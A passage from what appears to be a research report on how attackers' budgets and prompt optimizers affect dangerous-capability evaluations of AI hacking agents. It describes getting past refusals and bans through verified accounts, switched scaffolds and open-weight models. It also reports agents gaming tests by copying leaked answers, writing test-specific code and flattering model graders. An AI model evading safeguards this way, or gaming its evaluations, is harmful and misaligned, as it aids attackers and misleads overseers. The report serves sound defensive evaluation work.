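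F/B < 1 − p/p′.

A search that raises the success rate from 5% to 7% is therefore worth at most 29% of the budget, and one that doubles the success rate is worth at most half. A sensible attacker would spend well below these limits, because spending the full amount would cancel out the gain from the search.

Criminals with many possible victims have a further reason to spend less on searching for a better prompt. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents don't need to be expert hackers to be effective, because they can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. These criminals may gain more from adding targets than from improving the prompt.

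If an attacker wants one particular target, however, and the agent has almost no chance of success without a better prompt, p/p′ is close to zero and the formula allows nearly the whole budget to be spent on optimization. The attacker still has to keep enough money to carry out the attack.

Most criminals would plausibly spend a tenth to a third on optimization, and a determined attacker might spend half. The next table uses half to avoid underestimating the threat.

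| Level | Half the budget | Tokens | Short puzzle attempts ($0.42) | Long attempts ($10) | Network attacks ($50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $500 | 0.4 to 2.5 billion | 1,200 | 50 | 10 |
| OC2 | $5,000 | 4 to 25 billion | 12,000 | 500 | 100 |
| OC3 | $500,000 | 0.4 to 2.5 trillion | 1.2 million | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| OC4 | $5 million | 4 to 25 trillion | 12 million | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| OC5 | $500 million | 400 to 2,500 trillion | 1.2 billion | 50 million | 10 million |

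On short puzzles, even an amateur can afford a serious search. On several tasks, GEPA achieved much of its improvement within about 1,000 rollouts, and the Princeton team's gains cost less than $36. On long tasks, an OC3 group can afford a full search but an OC2 attacker can't. At $10 per rollout, an OC2 attacker can afford only a sixth of a 3,000-rollout search, while an OC3 group can afford 16 full searches. At $50 per rollout, the OC3 group can still afford three.

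Searching on a cheap model narrows this gap. An amateur could afford the $300 search from the earlier example, though it only helps if the prompt still works on the stronger model. The dollar figures matter little at OC5, because a state that wanted 50 million long attempts would probably run short of chips and practice targets before money.

### Knowing whether an attempt worked

A malicious actor can pay for more optimization attempts, but also needs a verifier to score them. Wei argues that performance in cybersecurity is especially cheap to improve because attackers get clear feedback on whether they have broken in. An attacker with a copy of the target software can check an exploit by running it, at almost no cost.

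The feedback is less reliable on a live network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on finding flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The paper's own scaffold, ARTEMIS, came second overall when it used a mix of models. But when it ran on GPT-5 alone, only 55% of the flaws it reported were valid, even though it has a component meant to filter out false reports. An attacker who used such reports as scores would reward many prompts for flaws that didn't exist. Failed attempts on a live network may also alert the defenders.

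Optimizing prompts is much harder for someone misusing a model for biology, because checking the model's answers may require skilled laboratory work that takes days or weeks. If each check took a week, a group working through them one at a time could complete about 50 in a year. GEPA's search uses 3,000 rollouts and needs a score for each.

Aum Shinrikyo's history suggests that money does not easily make up for a lack of skill. According to Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), the cult's biological program failed despite impressive resources and dedicated personnel. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who studied the cult, as saying that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience. Danzig considered chemical weapons more accessible to a trained person. The cult's failure predates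 language models and concerns laboratory skill, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt search.

An attacker could use a substitute for laboratory testing, such as a second model that grades the answers, or exam questions with published solutions. Either would allow thousands of cheap rollouts. But a grader with the same misconceptions as the first model would mark the resulting mistakes as correct, and exam questions test general knowledge, not whether a particular plan would work.

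In biology, the verifier therefore matters more than the budget at the lower levels. It matters less at the upper levels, because a state program can employ scientists who recognize a bad answer and use laboratories to test a promising one. Evaluators also have expert graders, so their searches can use feedback that an amateur with the same budget would lack. These conclusions are inferred from how optimizers work, because the experiments that measured what attackers could gain from a given budget all concern cybersecurity.

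### Skill, practice tasks and time

Running an optimizer takes some skill, but much less than building one. For the GEPA run described earlier, Chester needed only public puzzles, free software, a simple scoring formula and a tool that checks flags. The run's 250 attempts would cost about $90 at the price Kassianik and colleagues paid for GPT-5.5. A hobbyist could copy this setup, and a coding agent could write most of the program.

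Practice tasks are easy to find for common kinds of attack but scarce for unusual ones. An attacker who wants to break into industrial control systems may first have to build realistic replicas, which could cost more than the rollouts. In biology, building practice tasks requires the same expertise as checking the answers.

Developers' safeguards are another obstacle. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. A refusal costs the attacker little, but the optimizer can learn nothing from it except how to avoid refusals. A search also carries a higher risk of a ban than a single attack, because it sends the developer thousands of similar suspicious requests, any of which could trigger one.

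Attackers can get around some of these barriers. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after the researchers' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity checks. The researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two runs, but an attacker with a stolen or fraudulently verified account might see a similar improvement. Switching scaffolds can also help. On the university network, Claude Code refused to take part, while ARTEMIS used the same Claude model without refusals.

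The simplest way around bans is to use an open-weight model. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none of the 117 attempts, solved 86.4% of them and cost only six cents more per attempt than GPT-5.5. An attacker who runs such a model on private hardware has no account that a provider could ban. The attacker could also optimize a prompt on the open-weight model and save the closed model for the real attack, although prompts don't always transfer well between models.

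Attackers have limited time as well as limited money. The 41-day GEPA search from the earlier example is too long for OC1, which has several days, and probably for OC2, which has several weeks, but OC3 has several months and could finish it. An attacker with less time could test many prompts in parallel, as the simpler method in Chen's audit does, but couldn't use each result to write the next prompt.

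### How attackers' means grow after an evaluation

An evaluation takes place at one moment, but attackers may use the model for years. During that time the same budget will buy more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If the price of a rollout fell at the same rate, a given sum would buy

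2^(t/8)

times as many rollouts after t months. That is 2.8 times as many after one year and eight times after two. An OC1 attacker would reach OC2's current number of rollouts after about 27 months, and an OC2 attacker would need about 53 months to reach OC3's.

This is only a rough guide, because the eight-month figure reflects improvements in training methods, not what companies charge to run a finished model, and it leaves out cheaper chips. Attackers may also spend the savings on longer rollouts, since newer models make better use of large token budgets. The number of rollouts would then grow more slowly, but each would be more capable.

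Published scaffolds can help attackers faster than falling prices do. Lin, Jones and colleagues released ARTEMIS publicly to help defenders, but anyone can now build on it. On Cybench, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and an older scaffold, CyAgent (48.6% against 45.9%). On the live network, it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, on a scale that rewards severe and technically difficult findings. Each configuration had only one run, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, a person who downloads a better scaffold for free could gain more than an amateur's whole budget would buy.

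Developers can't withdraw a scaffold once it is public. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes an AI hacking framework called ARTEX that disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. The researchers counted internet addresses, so there may be fewer users than panels, and some users may be legitimate security testers.

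For an open-weight model, the relevant budget is the combined spending of everyone who uses it. If the operators of 8,427 control panels each spent an amateur's $500 on optimization, the total would be $4.2 million, close to the OC4 figure in the table. They would waste much of that money repeating one another's failures, but if one person found a good prompt and published it, the rest could use it.

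Suppose each user's search has a chance q of finding a prompt that lifts the model over a capability threshold, and that N users search independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each search has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (q), the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 1,000 searches and more than 99% for 5,000. Real users share tools and ideas, so their searches aren't independent, and the true figures would be lower. If no prompt can lift the model over the threshold, q is zero and no number of searches will succeed.

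Users of a closed model can share prompts too, but its developer can block widely known prompts, ban accounts or retire the model. With open weights, every published improvement remains usable for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

### What attackers are known to have done

Criminals already use agent scaffolds in real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks to carry out intrusions at machine speed. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one framework exploited flaws without human input, though the software's makers had already released patches for them. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another case, in which a financially motivated attacker used a team of agents to steal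 thousands of login credentials.

There is much less evidence that attackers run prompt optimizers. These cases show people using automated scaffolds, but not spending money to search systematically for better ones. The clearest documented use of GEPA on a hacking agent is still by Chester, who works for a security company.

Attackers may not need optimizers yet, if ready-made frameworks already succeed against poorly defended targets. But investigators would also have trouble detecting prompt optimization, because attackers can run it on their own computers, against practice targets, before they attack a victim. The victim's logs would contain only the commands that the finished agent sent, and these would look much the same whether its prompt came from an optimizer, a person or a public download.

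## What can a finished search say about prompts it did not try?

Suppose an evaluator has tried hundreds of prompts on a dangerous task, and the model has failed every time. An attacker will try different prompts, so the evaluator needs to know how likely one of those is to work. The calculation is simple if both draw prompts at random from the same pool. Real searches don't meet that condition, but the simple case shows how much evidence an upper bound on that likelihood requires.

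### The limit after a run of failures

Let f be the fraction of prompts in the pool that unlock the task, so that the model succeeds when it receives one of them. Each draw misses with probability 1 − f, so n independent draws find at least one working prompt with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If all n draws fail, large values of f become implausible, because they would almost certainly have produced a success. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of f at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures, the limit is about 1%.

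An attacker who tries N prompts succeeds with a probability of about Nf when f is small. To keep that probability below some level ε, the evaluator needs 3/n to be no more than ε/N, which means

n ≥ 3N/ε.

With ε at 5%, the evaluator needs 60 times as many draws as the attacker. If the attacker tries 100 prompts, the evaluator therefore needs 6,000 failures (5,841 without the approximations). At $10 per rollout, the attacker spends $1,000 and the evaluator spends $60,000 for one task. For an OC2 attacker, who could afford about 500 long attempts, the evaluator would need 30,000 failures at a cost of $300,000. For an OC3 group with 50,000 attempts, the cost would be $30 million.

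The multiple is so high partly because the evaluator is asking for two things at once: 95% confidence in the limit on f, and a 5% ceiling on the attacker's chances at that limit. Someone who evaluates many models could settle for less, namely that a search seldom comes up empty when the attacker then succeeds. The probability of that combination is

(1 − f)^n × [1 − (1 − f)^N],

and it stays below 5% for every value of f once n is seven times N. By this standard, 700 failures would be enough for an attacker with 100 prompts. However, it is a standard for the evaluator's long-run record, and it offers less assurance about any one model. After 700 failures, f could still be as high as 0.43%, at which the attacker would succeed 35% of the time.

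### Where the 60-fold figure goes wrong

In some respects, 60 is too high, because the calculation treats all failures alike. An agent that took over nine out of ten machines came much closer to succeeding than one that took over none. An evaluator who records how close each attempt came can extrapolate from fewer attempts.

Developers also have access that most attackers lack. They can test a model that doesn't refuse, and they can read its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses such signals to estimate how often a model fails in a rare way. Its method repeatedly shifts sampling toward unfinished outputs that look likely to end in the failure, which estimates the probability more efficiently than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language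 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses activations. These tools are new, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

In other respects, 60 is far too low, because optimizers build on earlier results. Suppose a working prompt must contain two pieces of advice, and each appears independently in 1% of random drafts. Only one random draft in 10,000 contains both, so an evaluator who draws 6,000 has a 55% chance of finding no working prompt. The formula would then give an attacker with 100 tries at most a 5% chance of success. That bound holds if the attacker also draws at random, since the actual chance is then 1%. But if the first piece improves results on its own, an optimizer can keep it and search for the second. It then has a 26% chance of finding both within 100 tries.

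When an evaluator uses an optimizer, it is harder to know how many independent draws the search represents. In the earlier GEPA example, 3,000 rollouts yielded 24 accepted prompts. Such a search may well beat random sampling, but it does not amount to 3,000 independent draws, or even 24, because each accepted prompt was a revision of an earlier one. And if the attacker's prompts rely on a tool or scaffold that the evaluator never used, no number of failed attempts can limit how well those prompts might work.

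### Tuning curves

Most prompts get a score, such as the share of puzzles solved, so the evaluator can also plot how the best score grows with the number of prompts tried. This plot is called a tuning curve. Researchers developed it for hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training a model. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. The simpler classifier did better until about ten settings had been tried, after which the neural network overtook it.

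The best of n scores is at most v only if all n of them are. If F(v) is the probability that one random prompt scores at most v, the probability for the best of n is therefore F(v)^n. Dodge and colleagues estimate F from the B scores they already have. Sorting these from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B, they estimate the expected best of n as

Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n].

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. The formula in effect draws from the observed scores with replacement, so it can pick the same prompt twice. Their unbiased alternative averages the best score over every possible set of n different prompts. For five prompts that scored 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30, the two methods give:

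| Prompts tried | Dodge and colleagues' estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 26.3 | 30.0 |

A slight underestimate does little harm in most research, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it makes a model look safer than it is. Both methods also treat each score as exact, although the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

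A more serious problem is that Dodge and colleagues' estimate can never exceed 30, the best score observed. The curve levels off there as n grows, even if a sixth prompt would have scored 80. Dodge and colleagues point out that their curves will appear to level off, and they make no claim about budgets larger than B. Because the formula causes this flattening, it is not evidence that the model would score no higher with more prompts.

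The usual error bars don't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues tested the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores. With 50 scores, its 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 scores contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) derives confidence bands that do achieve their stated coverage, assuming only that F is continuous. The bands apply to the median tuning curve, the score that half of all searches of a given size would exceed. To bound this curve up to k draws at 80% confidence, an evaluator needs about 6.25 × k draws. Beyond k draws, the upper band is the highest possible score. For an attacker who tries 100 prompts, the evaluator needs 625 draws, about a tenth of the 6,000 calculated above. The number is smaller because the guarantee is much weaker, covering only the median,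 which half of such attackers would exceed.

The bands also require prompts to be drawn independently. The simple sampling in Chen's audit comes close, because the model writes each prompt without seeing how earlier ones did. GEPA's prompts aren't independent, because it uses the results of earlier prompts to write new ones.

To extrapolate further beyond the prompts it tried, an evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the search space. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that performance falls away smoothly around the best settings. The chance that a random draw lands within a distance δ of the best score is then proportional to δ^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of settings that matter. Halving the remaining distance to the best score therefore takes 2^(γ/2) times as many draws, which is twice as many when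 γ is 2 and 16 times as many when γ is 8.

Fitting this form to the observed scores gives an estimate of the best possible score, with a confidence interval. That is close to what an evaluator wants, which is M, the best score among all the setups someone could try. To test the method, the researchers trained 1,024 models in each of three scenarios and forecast the tuning curve from 48 of them. The assumption-free bands became useless after eight draws, while the new bands extended past all 48 and contained the true curve whenever the assumption-free bands did.

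This may not carry over well to prompts. A small change in a learning rate usually has a small effect, but one added sentence can take an agent from never solving a task to solving it regularly. The estimated maximum also applies only to the space the evaluator sampled. If every draft used the same scaffold, the estimate leaves out any gain from a better scaffold.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

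Researchers have more experience with forecasting pass@k, where the prompt stays the same and only the number of attempts grows. Wei and colleagues cite a form that often fits such curves,

pass@k ≈ exp(−A × k^(−b)),

with A and b positive. An evaluator can fit it to a few attempts per task and extend the curve to thousands.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why power-law fits of this sort often forecast badly. The values of pass@k for different k come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also hold only at large k. If a test contains many fairly easy tasks and a few nearly impossible ones, the early part of the curve shows how quickly the model solves the easy tasks, and the fitted line wrongly predicts that it will soon solve the rest.

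They instead assume that the success probability p varies across tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. They compute pass@k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. They also put more attempts into the hardest tasks, because results on easy tasks are little help in predicting pass@k at large k. They made forecasts using roughly 1 to 100 attempts per task and checked them against 10,000 actual attempts per task. The new method was at least as accurate as the older ones for every model and budget they tested.

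No fitting method can remove all the uncertainty about what more attempts would find. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n attempts per task reveal only n features (moments) of the distribution of task difficulty, however many tasks the test contains. Suppose an agent gets one attempt per task and solves 10% of a very large test. The data would look the same whether every task has a 10% chance of success or the agent always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others. With 100 attempts per task, the agent would solve nearly all the tasks in the first case but still only 10% in the second. The paper recommends reading any forecast alongside the full range of extrapolations that fit the same data.

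All of these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts, such as self-reflection, repairing code after seeing it fail, and adaptive jailbreaks. Their forecast therefore doesn't cover the prompt refinement that did best in the Princeton study.

Evaluators can extrapolate from token budgets in a similar way, since success on AISI's security puzzles rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget. A model that scores 30% and gains four points per doubling would reach a threshold of 50% after five doublings, or 32 times the budget. But this trend cannot continue forever, and evaluators can't tell from the trend alone where it will bend. AISI considers it an open question whether evaluators can estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, and it is developing methods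 for doing so.

### Forecasting the best of many prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest existing forecast for prompt search. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one output from that prompt shows the behavior in question. An ordinary test can't distinguish a prompt that works once in 100,000 attempts from one that never works, but the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of prompts rise in a regular way as the sample grows.

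The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten prompts with the highest scores. If a fraction 1/n of all prompts score above ψ, then near the top

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. The researchers fit this line and extend it to larger values of n.

In effect, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the best 1% of prompts work at least once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the best 0.1% work at least once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for the best of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the best of 100,000. Those prompts would work about once in 460 attempts and once in 60, although a sample of 1,000 prompts would probably include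 none that worked nearly that often.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts per substance, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast results for much larger sets. In most tests, the behavior was producing one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate its probability without sampling any output. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

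| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the best prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance that any output shows the behavior, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the best prompt, the extreme-value forecast came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and low forecasts are the dangerous ones.

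A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 outputs from each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each output contained a keyword from the correct instructions. The forecasts for the best prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether that prompt would work more than half the time.

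This record is encouraging for forecasts one or two orders of magnitude ahead, but it concerns how often a model provides information it would normally refuse to give. Forecasting is harder for an agent that has to break into a network, because no single sentence counts as success and the evaluator has to measure each elicitation probability by running the agent repeatedly. With 1,000 prompts and 100 attempts each, that would cost $42,000 at $0.42 per attempt, the figure for short puzzles, and $1 million at $10 per attempt. If every attempt fails, all the measured probabilities are zero and there is no line to fit. The method is therefore most useful when a few prompts already work occasionally.

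Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the sample, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They see optimization as a complement to forecasting because the two methods make different errors. An optimizer can find prompts so unusual that nobody would send them, but it can also miss a behavior by searching in the wrong place or stopping before it finds the best prompt. An evaluator could forecast how well the best of 100,000 random prompts would do, then check whether an optimizer does better. If it doesn't, either the optimizer searched poorly or the forecast was too high.

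### Testing for a plateau

A more common approach is to search until the score stops rising. Wei and colleagues recommend that cybersecurity evaluations, at a minimum, increase the number of attempts and the rounds per attempt until performance saturates, and publish evidence that it has. The evaluator then needs a rule for deciding when the curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, use a cutoff of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

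Growth that slow is hard to establish with the 3/n limit. Suppose none of a model's 355 attempts at AISI's security puzzles succeeded during the final doubling of the budget, so the curve was flat. The 95% upper limit on the share that could have succeeded in that doubling is 3/355, or 0.85 percentage points. This equals 2.8 points per tenfold increase in budget, almost three times the one-point cutoff. Showing that growth is below the cutoff would take about 1,000 attempts with no success in the final doubling, and more if repeated attempts at the same puzzle tend to fail together.

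AISI is working on a related rule for token budgets, which it calls the "minimum informative budget". Evaluators would check whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute, so that they can tell a weak model from a test with too small a budget. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts. Measuring reach separates new abilities from greater reliability on tasks the model could already do. Requiring two successes excludes lucky results, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it could also exclude an attack that works one time in five, which may be often enough for an attacker.

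The same check would work for prompts. The evaluator would count the tasks that the model has solved with at least one prompt, and see whether new prompts still increase the count.

The choice of tasks can also produce a false plateau. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. If a test contained tasks of both lengths and none in between, the curve would rise, stay flat over a wide range of budgets and then rise again. Few evaluators would use a budget large enough to see the second rise. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

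### A plateau caused by the optimizer

Scores in a search can also level off because the optimizer is stuck. Imagine an agent can attack a set of web servers in two ways. Prompts that tell it to run standard scanning tools soon reach a score of 35% and can go no higher. Prompts that tell it to read the source code start at 15%, because the early drafts are clumsy, but would reach 60% with enough revision.

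An optimizer that always revises the best prompt finds the scanning approach and improves it to 35% within 500 rollouts. It then discards every draft that mentions source code, because those drafts score only 15%. The curve stays flat for the next 2,500 rollouts and would stay flat for 2.5 million. Every test based on the curve's slope would show a plateau, 25 points below what the model can do.

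Something similar happened in the GEPA experiments when the search always revised the best prompt. GEPA makes this less likely by keeping prompts that lead on at least one task. A lack of feedback can have the same effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 reached a plateau when it received no feedback on its answers. When it was told whether each answer was correct, it was still improving at the limit of 5 million tokens.

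Restarting the search from different prompts is a better test than extending it. Suppose 20% of starting prompts lead to the source-code approach, and a search from one of them needs only 500 rollouts to show that the approach is promising. One search of 3,000 rollouts then has an 80% chance of missing the approach, while six searches of 500 use the same number of rollouts and have a 26% chance of missing it. If separate searches keep leveling off at the same score, the plateau is more likely to reflect the model's capability, although the searches could still all miss the same approach if they use the same scaffold or the same model to write the prompts.

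Restarts also make the 3/n calculation usable again. Searches with independently chosen starting points don't depend on one another, unlike the prompts within a search, so each complete search can count as one draw. The fraction f then becomes the chance that a search of this kind succeeds. After ten failed searches, the 95% upper limit on that chance is 26%, and it takes 59 failed searches to lower it to 5%. With 3,000 rollouts per search at $10 per rollout, 59 searches would cost $1.77 million. The resulting bound would apply to an attacker who runs a single search of the same kind, but not to one who has a better optimizer or starts from a scaffold published after the evaluation.

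## When does more optimization inflate the score?

A search can also produce a score higher than the model would achieve for an attacker. This errs on the side of caution, but it can needlessly delay a release or restrict a useful model. The mistakes that inflate the score can also lead the search to a worse prompt, which hides capability.

### Selecting the luckiest prompt

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 prompts once each on 50 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. The standard error of each score is

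√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the best prompt will appear to score about 46%. On fresh tasks it will average 30% again.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more prompts. The best of 10 such prompts would appear to score 40%, and the best of 1,000 would appear to score 51%. The example assumes chance decides every attempt. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, the scores vary less and the inflation is smaller.

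The evaluator can run each prompt several times, or score the winner on held-out tasks:

| Procedure | Rollouts | Expected score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one run per task | 5,000 | 46% |
| 100 prompts, four runs per task | 20,000 | 38% |
| 100 prompts, 16 runs per task | 80,000 | 34% |
| One run per task, then the winner on 200 held-out tasks | 5,200 | 30% |

Held-out tasks correct the reported score and require 4% more rollouts, though someone has to write 200 more tasks. Repeated runs take far more rollouts, but they also help the search choose better prompts. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), some ordinary candidates scored as high as 80% by luck in a single validation run. Later candidates could not beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging 16 validation rollouts raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best from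 64.8% to 72.7%.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved programs built from small language models, recommends running each candidate three to five times. A compromise that uses fewer rollouts is to repeat only the highest-scoring prompts. Running the ten best prompts four more times on the 50 tasks would take 2,000 rollouts.

### Measured gaps between validation and test scores

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that writes reports with citations. GEPA selected one of seven prompts using 24 validation tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selected prompt raised the score by 0.202 on those tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 test tasks about other topics. Another search gained 0.290 on validation and 0.130 on the test, and a third gained 0.147 on validation and 0.112 on the test.

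Lumer and colleagues attribute most of the gap to selecting prompts on a small, noisy set. Their test results imply that an average gain over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so chance could easily add 0.1 to the selected prompt's measured gain.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a smaller gap. Across 17 searches that returned a revised prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions. Validation accuracy improved in 12 of the searches, but test accuracy fell in three of those. The optimizer had also read the validation questions, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

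When the search uses very few examples, the chosen prompt can be much worse than the original. *MAGE* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% after a search on 30 examples, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. In *BayesPO* (2026), a search on six examples added an overly specific rule about length, and accuracy on one task fell from 81% to 49%. The eight-point loss for Llama 3.3 70B in the HELM study was on the benchmark for which Aali and colleagues had the fewest validation questions (35).

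*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) traces this problem to work from 1995, in which more exhaustive searches for rules led to worse results on new data.

### Practice answers in the prompt

Evaluators usually guard against inflated scores by dividing the tasks into three sets. The optimizer reads transcripts from the training set, compares prompts on the validation set, and has no access to the test set. The evaluator then scores the final prompt once on the test set. If the evaluator looks at the result, revises the prompt, and tests again, the test set becomes another validation set.

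Mitra and Mahmud measured how much the score rises when the prompt optimizer can see the test questions. On 64 legal questions, the original prompt scored 68.8%. Optimization raised the score to 73.4% when the optimizer could not see the questions, and to 95.3% when its feedback included them.

An optimizer can copy answers straight into a prompt. Nearly half of the winning prompt in the citation study was an answer key, with training questions, exact answers and source addresses. The key did little to inflate the score. The prompt gained 0.090 on the questions in the key, about the same as on new topics, probably because the agent already answered 92% of those questions correctly. But on a hard security puzzle, a copied flag would turn every failure into a success.

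Evaluators can search the final prompt for copied text. Mitra and Mahmud looked for eight-word sequences from the benchmark and found none in 16 of 19 prompts, and only generic phrases in the other three. But this check misses paraphrased text and any answers that the agent finds elsewhere.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract-review test, but the pass rate was 68.1% in a clean workspace without tools.

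The expected answer for one of the 47 cases wrongly treated an ordinary period as a serious violation. No honest agent could have passed that case, so the perfect score exposed the leak. Wahi now adds impossible cases to tests on purpose and calls them canaries. In a security evaluation, a canary could be a puzzle whose flag appears only in a file the agent should not be able to reach.

### Shortcuts that survive a held-out test

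A held-out test cannot catch a shortcut that also works on the held-out tasks. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found such a shortcut in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. In 21 of the 35 practice questions, one option was a statement that another option was correct but that a stronger result was possible. An option of this kind was the right answer all 21 times, and three scaffold optimizers found the pattern.

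The test questions had the same pattern. With one evolved scaffold, a very small model correctly answered all 53 test questions containing that option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

*TextReg* (2026) similarly warns that an optimized prompt can do well on held-out tasks from the same source but fail on harder or slightly different ones. Evaluators should therefore split tasks by source, much as Lumer and colleagues split them by topic. For security puzzles, this could mean holding out whole competitions or classes of flaw.

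Models will fit a test without being told to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three frontier models wrote GPU programs in a simple loop that kept the fastest version. Some of the programs contained special branches for the configurations in the test. The researchers kept one configuration out of the search and scored it once at the end.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) measured the effect of showing the scoring code to agents that were improving signal-processing programs. Seeing the code raised the original score by 0.093 on average, but the advantage shrank to 0.009 on signals of a different kind.

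### Answers that please the grader

Even with separate tasks, a search can exploit mistakes in the scoring. The risk is greatest when another model grades the output, because some styles of writing earn credit that the content doesn't deserve.

In one of Wahi's searches, a model graded an agent's explanations of defects in contracts. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard opening full of terms the grader rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

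In another case, an optimizer working on a software-quality grader replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader's answers became unreadable, so the scoring program substituted a default rating of 3 out of 5. The default happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original grader's ratings had been, so the system selected the broken prompt.

These are one developer's reports from production systems, not controlled experiments, but the mechanism is general and would matter in a biological evaluation. If a model graded plans for producing a pathogen, the search might favor prompts that add confident technical language and plausible citations but leave in a mistake that would make the plan fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that once such a shortcut enters a reusable prompt, it can affect every later answer.

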